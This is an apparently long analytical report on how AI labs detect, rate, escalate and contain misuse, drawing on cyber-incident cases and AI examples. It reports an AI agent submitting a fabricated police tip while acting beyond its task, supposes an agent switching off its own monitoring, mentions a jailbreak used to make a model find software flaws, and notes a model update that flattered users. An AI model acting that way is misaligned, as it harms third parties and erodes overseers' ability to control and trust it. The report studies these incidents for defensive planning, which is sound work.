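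These cases are weak evidence of how much a typical investigation misses, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new, and could choose only from operations it had found. Some of the culprits were also careless. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server used in the attacks, along with access credentials for several messaging bots. More disciplined criminals may have avoided detection.

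OpenAI's October 2026 report on the Iranian operation with seven invented reporters has the same limitation. Ahmed writes that the operatives used ChatGPT to create the reporters' personas and write their articles, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the articles seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets were publishing them. OpenAI must therefore have stopped the operation after some articles were published. Ahmed does not say when the first article was published or detected, so readers cannot calculate the delay from that account.

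### Reports and tests from outside

Outsiders see the effects of misuse, which a lab often can't. A lab may know that a customer asked for help with a phishing page but not whether anyone fell for it. Security companies see the attacks themselves. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on a method of attacking hotel guests through the Wi-Fi, and Anthropic later connected the method to the Russian operation. Researchers can also help. In 2020, the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups, used a shared ticket system to pass reports to platforms.

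Outsiders also need to know which lab to contact, and OpenAI is trying to make its images easier to trace. It attaches origin information to each image file and adds an invisible watermark designed to survive changes such as screenshots. It has also previewed a website where anyone can check whether an image came from its tools. That could help an election official who finds a fake photograph of a polling place, if the image was made with OpenAI's tools. Someone who receives a scam email has no comparable way to trace the text.

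Outside testers look for weaknesses before attackers use them. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed, who worked on the study, reports that six chatbots all refused to endorse false claims about elections, even when pressed. But every image, video and audio tool the team tried produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to identify such fakes, even images they had made themselves. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, also warned before the vote that people could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular models.

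The October tests showed how quickly such results go out of date. In the earlier round, ChatGPT sometimes produced realistic fakes, but in October it answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. OpenAI announced that change on October 20, though it is unclear whether the tests prompted the change. Two other products had become worse. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

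One of the tests also shows why a single company may miss misuse. The testers asked Runway, an AI video and image company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. Its tool made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to change the mail to ballots, which it did. Runway had a record of a suspicious request with a harmless result, and Google had a record of a small edit to an existing picture, but neither company had a record of both steps.

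These tests measured what the tools would produce, not whether the companies would notice the misuse. A lab could have flagged the testers' accounts without saying so, or missed them completely. To measure detection, a lab would have to let trusted testers run an invented campaign without warning its investigators, then time how long the investigators took to find it.

### Missed warnings in Ireland and Philadelphia

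Ireland's public health service, the HSE, had several chances to stop a ransomware attack in 2021. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The consulting firm PwC reviewed the attack for the HSE and published a detailed timeline that December.

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 18 | An employee opens a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email, which infects the computer. |
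| March 31 | Antivirus software detects two tools that ransomware gangs often use, but its settings allow it only to monitor them. |
| May 7 | The attackers get into the HSE's servers. |
| May 13 | The HSE's security supplier emails staff about unhandled threats on at least 16 systems, going back to May 7. Staff have the servers restarted. |
| May 14 | The attackers set off the ransomware in the early hours. |

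The software detected the intrusion after 13 days, which left more than six weeks to respond, but the HSE did not investigate the alerts. In the final days, a hospital also reported suspicious activity, but HSE staff wrongly concluded that it had started there. The HSE had to shut down its computer systems across the country. Hospitals went back to paper records and canceled appointments, and full recovery took months.

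One of the two tools, Mimikatz, steals passwords from a computer's memory, and the other, Cobalt Strike, lets someone control the computer remotely. Security testers use both, but there is hardly ever an innocent reason for both to appear on an ordinary health service computer. The share of these alerts that were real must have been far higher than the 2 percent in the election example, so it would be too generous to blame the flood of false alarms that any large organization gets. A lab could pick out a few signals like this and have them page someone immediately instead of joining the general queue.

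The same criminals also got into the network of Ireland's Department of Health. The national cybersecurity center began investigating suspicious activity there on May 13 and installed additional security tools. When the attackers tried to run their ransomware the next morning, the defenses stopped it.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a different kind of failure because it seems to have raised no alarm at the time. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a police page about an unsolved murder. At 11:27 p.m., according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model submitted a form claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but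 had not prohibited submitting forms.

Claude's false tip was not misuse, but it tested Anthropic's ability to detect trouble, and Anthropic did poorly. It discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on October 7. The department called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the department's own staff found the tip in the website's records only after Anthropic contacted them.

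The tip did little harm because the police website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police did not explain why, and Anthropic deserves little credit for the outcome. If the tip had reached the homicide unit, detectives could have spent more than two months looking for a witness who did not exist.

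## Severity ratings and the authority to act

After a reviewer concludes that an alert is real, the lab must decide how serious it is and who should deal with it. Response teams begin with triage, which means sorting reports by credibility and urgency. They then give the incident a severity rating, a level or score that determines who must be called. Escalation means passing the incident to someone with more authority or expertise.

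Ratings are useful mainly because people can agree on them in advance. An analyst who sees something strange at 3 a.m. may hesitate to wake a vice president over a hunch. If the lab has already decided that every level 2 incident goes to the vice president at any hour, the analyst only has to judge whether this is a level 2.

Incidents can be rated quickly. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, a US government agency that reports an incident gets a tracking number and a risk rating within one hour.

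### The UK's six categories

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the spy agency GCHQ, and the police rate the severity of cyber incidents on a shared six-level scale that dates from 2018. NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023) sets out what belongs at each level and who usually leads the response.

| Category | Typical attack | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers and the Cabinet Office, with NCSC coordinating the technical side |
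| 2. Highly significant | Serious impact on central government, essential services, the economy or a large share of the population | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious impact on a large organization or on local government | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious impact on a medium-sized organization | NCSC or police |
| 5. Moderate | Attack on a small organization | Police, usually regional or local |
| 6. Localised | Attack on an individual | Local police |

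An incident can get a rating before anyone has proved damage. Category 4 includes attacks that pose a "considerable risk" to a large organization, and Category 5 includes "preliminary indications" of activity against one. A hospital with a few odd login attempts would therefore have a category and someone to lead the response.

Only the NCSC's incident management team and its counterparts in law enforcement may assign a category, so a victim can't raise the rating to get more help or lower it to avoid embarrassment. Labs have a similar reason not to let sales staff assign ratings, since they may not want to upset a large customer.

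Few reports reach the top of the scale. NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were "nationally significant", the label for the top three categories. The year before, it received 1,727 reports, supported 429 incidents and rated 204 as nationally significant, according to *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike* (Infosecurity Magazine). Of those 204, 18 were in Category 2 and none were in Category 1, which leaves 186 in Category 3.

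The number of serious incidents fell by 61 percent while reports rose by 6 percent. Attacks may have become milder, or the NCSC's staff may have become stricter about what counts as "serious". We can't tell which from the totals alone, because the categories depend on judgment. A lab that publishes similar counts should include a few examples from each level, so readers can tell whether its standards have changed.

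### The US scoring formula

A formula is one way to make ratings more consistent. *Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from the University of Maryland, criticized a 0-to-5 severity scale because it had no standard method for assigning incidents to levels. Without one, two careful analysts could rate the same attack differently.

CISA's National Cyber Incident Scoring System (NCISS) breaks the decision into eight smaller ones. As *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains, each of eight categories has a weight, and each possible answer within a category has a score. The analyst chooses an answer for each category, multiplies its score by the weight, and adds up the results:

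total = sum of (weight × answer score)

severity = 100 × (total − lowest possible total) ÷ (highest possible total − lowest possible total)

The second line rescales the result so that the mildest possible incident scores 0 and the worst scores 100. Each score falls into a color-coded band, from white (negligible) through green (low priority) to black (emergency).

Organizations have no official set of weights to copy. US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* lets anyone try the method, but its example values are "notional" and differ from CISA's own settings. US-CERT recommends that organizations choose weights to suit their own work, which is sensible, but a score of 60 at one organization may then not mean the same severity as a 60 at another.

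### Scoring an AI misuse case

The table gives severity scores for three hypothetical cases. In the first, the fraud ring uses a lab's model to send 50 scam messages an hour that pretend to come from a bank, and some people reply with their card details. In the second, a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital and disables its appointment system for a day. In the third, a user has obtained real help toward making a dangerous pathogen but has not yet acted on it.

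The weights and answers are invented. Each answer runs from 0 to 100 and the weights add to 100 percent, so the severity is a weighted average.

| Category | What it covers | Weight | Scam ring | Hospital | Pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional impact | What the victim can no longer do | 20% | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Observed activity | How far the attacker has got | 10% | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Location of activity | Which part of a network the attacker reached | 15% | 0 | 60 | 0 |
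| Actor characterization | The attacker's skill and intent | 5% | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Information impact | What data the victim lost | 20% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Recoverability | How hard it is to undo the damage | 10% | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Cross-sector dependency | How far other industries rely on the victim | 10% | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Potential impact | How bad it could become | 10% | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| **Severity** | | | **28** | **61** | **24** |

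For the scam ring, three categories contribute nothing, and the other five give

(0.10 × 100) + (0.05 × 60) + (0.20 × 50) + (0.10 × 40) + (0.10 × 10) = 10 + 3 + 10 + 4 + 1 = 28.

If the lab calls an incident manager for any score of 40 or more, the hospital case gets a manager and the other two stay with the analyst on duty. The pathogen case could kill far more people than the others, but it has the lowest score. It gets the most severe rating for recoverability and potential impact, but those add only 20 points together, and there is no damaged network to add more.

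Changing the weights helps a little. If potential impact counts for 40 percent and the other weights shrink in proportion, the pathogen case rises to 49 and is assigned a manager. It still scores below the hospital case, which drops to 57, because an average lets several zeros offset one very severe rating.

The formula also works badly when many people are each harmed a little. An analyst would give nearly the same answers for a ring that cheats 10 people and a ring that cheats 10,000, because no category covers the number of victims. The analyst could use potential impact to reflect the difference, but even the highest answer there would raise the ring's score only from 28 to 37. The UK's categories have a similar gap. An attack on one person is in Category 6 and an attack with a serious impact on a large share of the population is in Category 2, but none of the categories in between covers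 10,000 separate victims.

Another British scale handles this better. The independent Cyber Monitoring Centre rates incidents from 1 to 5 using factors such as the affected population and the financial impact (IT Brew, 2025). Losses often spread well beyond the first victim. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from the 2025 attack on its systems, according to Constantin, while the Centre estimated the cost to the UK economy at about £1.9 billion across more than 5,000 organizations.

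Nobody has good loss figures in the first hour, but a lab can make a rough estimate from its own records. If 1 in 100 recipients of the ring's 1,200 messages loses $500, the total is $6,000. The lab should also estimate the total by the next morning, in case the harm is compounding.

A better rule for a lab would be to rate each kind of harm separately and use the highest rating. The lab might use separate scales for deaths and injuries, money lost, the number of people affected, and damage to computer systems. The pathogen case would then go straight to the top level. This method produces more false alarms, because a single mistaken answer can raise the whole rating. That is tolerable if a high rating only brings in a more senior person and doesn't trigger a punishment.

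A lab should also rate the whole campaign instead of each account. NCISS allows for this by including connections between incidents as a factor in its ratings. Each of the small tasks in the 2025 Claude Code espionage campaign might have received a low score by itself.

Control incidents are even harder to score, and the guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 leaves a severity score for them to future work. An agent that switches off its own monitoring and then does nothing else causes no loss of money or data. It would score close to zero on the formula above, yet most labs would want an executive to know within the hour.

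China has gone further with official ratings for AI services. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes guidelines from a national standards committee that sort generative AI incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models. Zhang and colleagues caution that China's current measures mostly address content and security, and much less catastrophes.

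### SingHealth, 2018

A good severity scale is useless if staff are afraid to use it. In 2018 attackers stole the personal details of about 1.5 million patients from SingHealth, Singapore's largest group of public hospitals and clinics. They also took the prescription records of about 160,000 of those patients, including the prime minister. A government-appointed committee of inquiry published its report in January 2019.

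IHiS, the agency that ran SingHealth's computers, had procedures for reporting security incidents. A security incident response manager looked into suspicious events, and an information security officer for SingHealth was supposed to make sure senior management heard about them.

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 11–13 | Administrators notice unauthorized logins and failed attempts to get into the patient database. |
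| June 26 | They see more failed attempts. |
| June 27 | The attackers begin copying patient records. |
| July 4 | A database administrator notices strange queries and works with colleagues to stop them. |
| July 9 | IHiS's senior management learns of the attack. |
| July 10 | IHiS tells the national Cyber Security Agency. |

Management heard nothing during the 16 days between the first warning and the start of the theft. The committee found that the response manager misunderstood what counted as a security incident and when to report one. The manager also expected reporting to put more pressure on the team, and seems to have worried about looking bad if the alarm was false. The security officer did not understand the technical information and in practice left the decision to the response manager.

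The committee concluded that the theft had not been inevitable, and the events of July 4 support that conclusion, since ordinary administrators stopped the copying once they recognized it. Still, the attackers might have succeeded anyway, because they were skilled and had been inside the network since August 2017.

IHiS dismissed the response manager and another employee, demoted the security officer, and fined several senior managers, including its chief executive. The government accepted the committee's recommendations, which included training staff better to recognize and report incidents, agreeing on communication channels, and testing the response plan regularly.

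Before the inquiry, the response manager had good personal reasons to wait. Reporting meant more work immediately and perhaps embarrassment later, while staying silent seemed to have no consequences. A lab can change those incentives by requiring staff to report suspicions and never penalizing an honest false alarm. It should also give analysts a second person to call, so that one reluctant manager can't hold up a report.

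### Twitter and the New York Post, 2020

Twitter's mistake was to act on too little evidence. On October 14, 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story based on emails it said came from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. Twitter stopped users from sharing links to the story, even in private messages, and locked the newspaper out of its account.

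Twitter's policy against distributing hacked material let people discuss a hack but not post the stolen material or link to it. The *Post* had printed images of the emails, but Twitter did not know whether they had been hacked. The newspaper said they came from a laptop that its owner had left at a repair shop.

Senior executives made the decision, and Vijaya Gadde, the head of legal, policy and trust, played a central part. Internal messages released two years later show a communications employee struggling to see which policy justified the block, and a company lawyer arguing that caution was reasonable because the material might have been hacked. Yoel Roth, who ran the site integrity team, later said the evidence had not been strong enough for him to be comfortable removing the story. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, told the Senate that Twitter had interpreted the material as hacked without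 other evidence.

The executives feared a repeat of 2016, when Russian intelligence officers stole emails from Democrats and leaked them during the campaign. Officials and researchers had warned the platforms to expect something similar in 2020. Those warnings were reasonable, but they made it easy to assume a hack before anyone had established that there was one.

Twitter changed the rule a day later. Gadde announced that the company would remove hacked material only if the hackers or people working with them had posted it, and would otherwise add a label. Users could share the story again by October 16. But the newspaper's account stayed locked until October 30 because Twitter wanted the newspaper to delete its original posts and did not normally reverse penalties imposed under an old rule. Twitter eventually changed that practice too.

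Twitter responded quickly, identifying the story, making a decision and containing the spread within hours. But speed only helps when the decision is right, and a restriction can do harm even if it is easy to remove. Twitter restored the links, but the newspaper had already lost two days of readers just before an election.

On the same day, Facebook reduced how often the story appeared in people's feeds while it waited for outside fact-checkers, but did not block the links. Mark Zuckerberg later estimated that the restriction lasted five to seven days. This did less damage than Twitter's block, but a temporary measure that depends on someone else's verdict can last a long time if the verdict never arrives. Setting an expiry time at the start would avoid that.

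### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Most of the victims were at the local secondary school. The attacker then died by suicide.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, after its automated systems and investigators identified the account as promoting violence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the user had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some wanted to alert the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

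At the time, OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company said it had not found credible or imminent planning in this account. It contacted the police after the attack.

In this case, detection worked and the right people saw the report, but the rule was too narrow. It suited someone who announces an attack for that afternoon, but not someone who might spend months moving toward one. Almost eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so even a perfect prediction in June would arguably not have shown an imminent threat.

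The ban also did less than it appeared to. Closing an account stops misuse of the lab's service, but the person may remain just as dangerous, and the lab can no longer see what they are writing. The attacker had opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the attacker's name.

About two weeks after the attack, OpenAI described a new procedure in a letter to the Canadian government. Investigators could now refer a case even if the user had not discussed a target, method and time. Specialists in mental health and behavior would help with difficult cases, and the company would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. OpenAI said it would have referred the June account under the new rules. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized to the town in April.

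No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, and had once taken guns from it and later returned them. A report from OpenAI might have made officers look again, or they might have filed it with the earlier ones without acting on it.

### The case against reporting more users

A low threshold for telling the police also harms people. Some people who write violent things to chatbots are novelists, some are angry, and some have frightening thoughts they don't intend to act on. A visit from armed officers can be traumatic for them and occasionally dangerous. After the attack, OpenAI said it had to weigh the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

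The numbers make this objection stronger. Suppose a lab has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence. The next table compares two invented thresholds.

| Threshold | Planners referred | Innocent people referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| Low | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |

The lower threshold finds 60 more dangerous people but also refers 950 more innocent people to the police, about 16 for each additional dangerous person. The lab still wrongly refers only 1 in 100,000 of its innocent users, which would be an impressive error rate for almost any other purpose. Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on what the police do with a referral, because 16 polite phone calls might seem justified to prevent a possible massacre, but 16 armed raids would not.

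A reporting threshold that seems reasonable in Canada could be dangerous elsewhere. A lab with users all over the world would be sending reports to some police forces that jail people for criticizing the government.

The objection is also about privacy. If people believe that a company will report their darkest thoughts, they may stop sharing them with a chatbot that could have encouraged them to get help. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police because those conversations are so private. A company that expects to make more referrals may also start reading more conversations to find them.

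The Tumbler Ridge case provides a reasonable reply to much of this. OpenAI had already flagged the conversations, had people read them, and judged them serious enough for a ban. Referring such a case would not have required any new surveillance. The dispute is only about what should happen to the few cases that get that far.

The police may also know things the lab doesn't. A violent conversation is more alarming if officers have recently removed guns from the user's house. The lab can't check this, so a rule that requires it to establish the danger alone will miss some cases that would be obvious to someone with both sets of facts.

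The reply supports a middle position, in which the lab no longer requires an attack to be imminent but still requires the threat to be credible and the possible harm serious. It doesn't justify reporting everyone who triggers a filter. A trained person should read the conversation in context before any referral, and a specialist should help when the meaning is unclear. The lab should send only the relevant messages, say plainly how uncertain it is, and use a non-emergency contact unless someone is in immediate danger. It should also publish how many referrals it makes in each country and, where the police will say, how many proved useful. Outsiders need those figures to judge whether the new threshold is too low.

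Laws may separately require a lab to report certain incidents, but the lab still has to decide what to do about a user whose worrying behavior doesn't meet the legal threshold for reporting.

### Calling a superior

Telling a manager is very different from telling the police. A false alarm costs the manager some sleep and costs the user nothing, so the threshold can be much lower. Calling is worthwhile if

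chance that the incident is real × harm avoided > cost of the call.

If a call costs $100 of a manager's time and an early response to a real incident saves $20,000, the analyst should call whenever the chance that the incident is real is above 0.5 percent. The lab should therefore accept up to 199 false alarms for each real incident.

That calculation assumes the manager can handle all the calls. Every alert from the election filter described earlier would pass the 0.5 percent test, but a manager who got a call every ten minutes would soon stop answering. The 38 alerts a week that remained after the second automated check would mean five or six calls a day, which is manageable, especially if the analyst can save the mild cases for the morning.

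Analysts can then simply call if they can't find an innocent explanation for an alert within, say, 30 minutes. They don't need to know who is responsible or whether the harm has begun, which is the kind of certainty the response manager at SingHealth was waiting for.

### Deciding in advance who may act

Once the right person is on the phone, the next delay is waiting for permission to act. Suppose the lab requires a lawyer, a privacy specialist and a manager to approve any action against the fraud ring. If they review the case one after another, taking 4 hours, 3 hours and 1 hour, the ring sends another 400 messages in the meantime. If the analyst can pause the account after 15 minutes, the ring sends only about a dozen. The lawyer and the privacy specialist can then review the case at the same time, and the lab can lift the pause if they find a problem.

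This works because pausing an account is reversible. If the customer turns out to be innocent, they lose access for a few hours and get an apology. Other steps can't be taken back, and they need a more senior person. A lab might divide the authority like this:

| Step | Can the lab undo it? | Who decides | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause an individual's account | Yes | Analyst on duty | The pause ends after 12 hours unless a manager renews it |
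| Pause a large business customer | Partly, since its own users lose service | Incident manager on call | Someone phones the customer immediately |
| Give a user's messages to the police | No | Head of investigations or a named deputy | A lawyer and a behavior specialist advise by a set deadline |
| Publicly blame a person or government | No | A named executive | A second team checks the evidence |

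The second row is there because a reversible step can still be harmful. For example, thieves who have stolen a hospital's API key may be sending requests through the same account that the hospital's own software uses to reach the model. An analyst who pauses the whole account stops the thieves but also cuts off the hospital. The incident manager may know whether the stolen key can be cancelled without pausing the account.

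The lab should name one person to decide on irreversible steps, and at least one deputy. OpenAI's discussion of the Tumbler Ridge account involved about a dozen people, and a group that size can easily disagree without anyone feeling responsible for the result. The person deciding should hear the disagreement, make a choice and write down the reason. In an urgent case, the deputy should have full authority to act if that person doesn't answer within 15 minutes.

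Lawyers and privacy specialists should have a deadline as well. They might get one hour when someone's life could be in danger and a day when the risk is less pressing. The lab shouldn't skip their review altogether, because it can't retrieve messages after sending the wrong person's to the police. But if the deadline passes, the decider should go ahead with whatever advice is available, so that an unanswered email to the legal department doesn't block action in an emergency.

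Twitter's case suggests that each step also needs a standard of evidence. Twitter's policy covered what to do with hacked material but gave staff too little help in deciding whether material was hacked. A lab could allow a 12-hour pause on reasonable suspicion, but require two independent signs of misuse for a permanent ban and still stronger evidence before publicly naming a culprit.

### Triggers and promises

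Some labs already tie safety measures to triggers, though mostly for a different purpose. Zhang and colleagues recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards if its model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. If tests suggest that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer might have to improve its security or delay the release. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, called these "if-then commitments". They appeal because people can agree on what to do in a dangerous situation without first agreeing on how likely it is.

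These triggers depend on what a model can do, while a severity rating depends on what someone is doing with it. Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so their paper is better evidence for planning ahead than for any particular emergency procedure. It does include some measures for an ongoing emergency, such as suspending or restricting access to a dangerous model and calling in outside experts who have already passed a security check.

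The same if-then structure would suit live misuse, because nobody would have to invent a policy during an attack. A lab could decide in advance that if an account appears to be attacking a hospital, the analyst pauses it immediately and calls the incident manager. If the manager finds several linked accounts, the lab pauses all of them and brings in the head of investigations.

Such triggers should work even when the evidence is uncertain. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. The staff at SingHealth, by contrast, waited for proof when they got their first warnings.

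A voluntary trigger is weak because the company can remove it. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of the 20 companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had failed to publish the policies they promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that one company could not solve the problem by itself. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to put such requirements into law.

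A company under commercial pressure could abandon its incident rules in the same way, and outsiders would be less likely to notice because they rarely see those rules. During an attack, it might decide that a customer is too valuable to suspend. Managers should be able to override a trigger, because no one can foresee every case, but only with a written reason and a second signature from someone who isn't responsible for sales. The board, or whoever reviews the company's incidents, should receive a copy within a day.

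## What can be limited in the first hours

Once someone has given the order to act, a response team has to limit the harm with the tools it already has. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) distinguishes this step, containment, from remediation, which fixes the underlying problem and usually takes longer. If a model is giving a user dangerous help, the lab can disable the account in minutes but may need weeks to change the model so that it no longer gives anyone that help.

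Platforms, CERTs and labs have similar options, although a CERT usually has to ask someone else to carry them out.

| Aim | Platform | CERT | AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a known source | Remove a post or account | Ask the owner to isolate an infected computer | Suspend an account |
| Slow the harm | Limit sharing, or show a post to fewer people | Ask networks to block the attackers' servers | Cut the number of requests users can make |
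| Close a weakness | Tighten a filter | Ask users to install a patch | Tighten or retrain a classifier |
| Switch something off | Freeze comments or close a group | Ask users to disconnect a product | Disable a feature, or withdraw the model |

### A lab's containment tools

O'Brien and colleagues sorted a lab's options into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing capabilities or features, banning some uses, and shutting the model down. They were thinking about catastrophes, but the same tools work against a fraud ring. The next table covers the tools a lab is most likely to need. The times are rough estimates and assume the lab has built and tested each tool beforehand.

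| Tool | Time to take effect | Reversibility | Cost to innocent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Minutes | Easy | None if it's the right account, but a business customer's own users may lose service |
| Cut rate limits | Minutes | Easy | Heavy users have to wait |
| Disable a tool or feature, such as web browsing | Minutes to hours | Easy | Everyone who relies on it loses it |
| Tighten a classifier's threshold | Minutes to hours | Easy | The filter blocks more harmless requests |
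| Retrain a classifier | Hours to weeks | Easy if the lab keeps the old one | Depends on the new false-alarm rate |
| Serve only approved customers | Hours | Easy, though other customers may have left | Everyone else loses access |
| Roll back to an older model | About a day | Easy | Everyone gets a weaker model, and some customers' software may break |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | Slow if someone outside the lab must approve its return | Everyone loses it |

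Rate limits are useful while the lab is working out who is responsible. The fraud ring in the earlier example sends 50 scam messages an hour. If the lab caps all new accounts at 10 messages an hour during a six-hour investigation, the ring sends 60 messages instead of 300, and most ordinary users never notice the cap. The cap works much less well if the ring has spread its work over many accounts.

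Tightening a threshold affects more innocent people. In the election filter example, it raised the share of violations caught from 70 to 95 percent, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. If the filter blocks conversations automatically, the change stops 5 more violations per million conversations and blocks 900 more harmless ones. A lab might reasonably accept that for an afternoon, but probably not for a year.

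The lab can make false alarms less annoying by passing blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it thought the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. People who asked about their lab results got an answer from the weaker model. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut the number of requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in its tests. Virology and toxicology requests were still sent there, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

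Rolling back a model is slower than changing its instructions. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on a Friday and soon found that it flattered users excessively. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday as a partial fix, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The problem wasn't misuse, but a lab that found an update unusually easy to abuse would need the same rollback process, and it should probably also apply a quick, imperfect limit first.

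Some customers can't safely lose a model even for a day. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that labs keep a list of customers, such as emergency services, who would keep access when others lose it. Labs should also agree with those customers on a substitute, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human operators. Their contracts should include the right to restrict service. But in one of the paper's invented scenarios, the lab cuts off every customer because attackers might hack into the approved accounts.

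### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Companies have withdrawn AI models quickly before. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would be more hesitant to withdraw a model once it was part of other people's products.

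Fable 5 was a much larger test. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a few trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and used it to have Fable 5 identify software flaws. On June 12 the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported by 12:25 a.m. the next day that the company had disabled both, so a lab can withdraw a major model within about seven hours.

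The order didn't apply to Americans, but Anthropic cut them off too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days later. Companies should build narrower controls before an emergency, because a company that can't tell which users an order covers has to restrict all of them.

The withdrawal probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government may have had concerns it didn't disclose. But if the tests were accurate, anyone who wanted this kind of help could have got it from another model that evening.

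Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared way to rate jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first if other models can do the same work. A rating like this could help a lab decide whether to withdraw the model or just retrain a filter, which might be enough for a narrow jailbreak.

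### Facebook's break-glass measures

Facebook had an emergency playbook of limits ready for the 2020 US election and turned some of them on before the vote, NPR (2021) reported from documents leaked by Frances Haugen. These break-glass measures included showing people less news from untrustworthy sources, slowing the growth of political groups, and requiring some groups' administrators to approve posts before they appeared.

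The day after the election, supporters of President Trump created a Facebook group called Stop the Steal, which falsely claimed that Democrats were stealing the election. It gained more than 300,000 members in about a day, and Facebook removed it on November 5. Smaller groups with similar names and messages soon replaced it.

Facebook nevertheless rolled back as many as 22 measures at some point after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Haugen said the company did this "to prioritize growth over safety." According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Facebook spokesperson Andy Stone told reporters that the measures the company still needed had stayed in place "well into February." Both accounts could be partly right, since Facebook had dozens of measures and did not lift them all at once.

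On January 6, 2021, rioters broke through the last police barricades and began entering the Capitol just after 2 p.m. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook didn't use its most powerful break-glass measures until the violence began. Managers approved several more at emergency meetings later that day. Facebook required more group administrators to approve posts and automatically shut off comments in groups where hateful or violent comments became common. The company had the tools ready and could turn them on within hours, but people had already spent two months organizing.

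An internal Facebook task force later concluded, in a report published in BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, that the company had been so focused on fake accounts that it was slow to act against real people working together. Staff had judged posts and groups one at a time, and many of them broke no rule on their own. About 0.3 percent of the people who sent invitations to Stop the Steal groups sent 30 percent of the invitations, so a low daily cap on invitations might have slowed the groups' growth while barely affecting anyone else.

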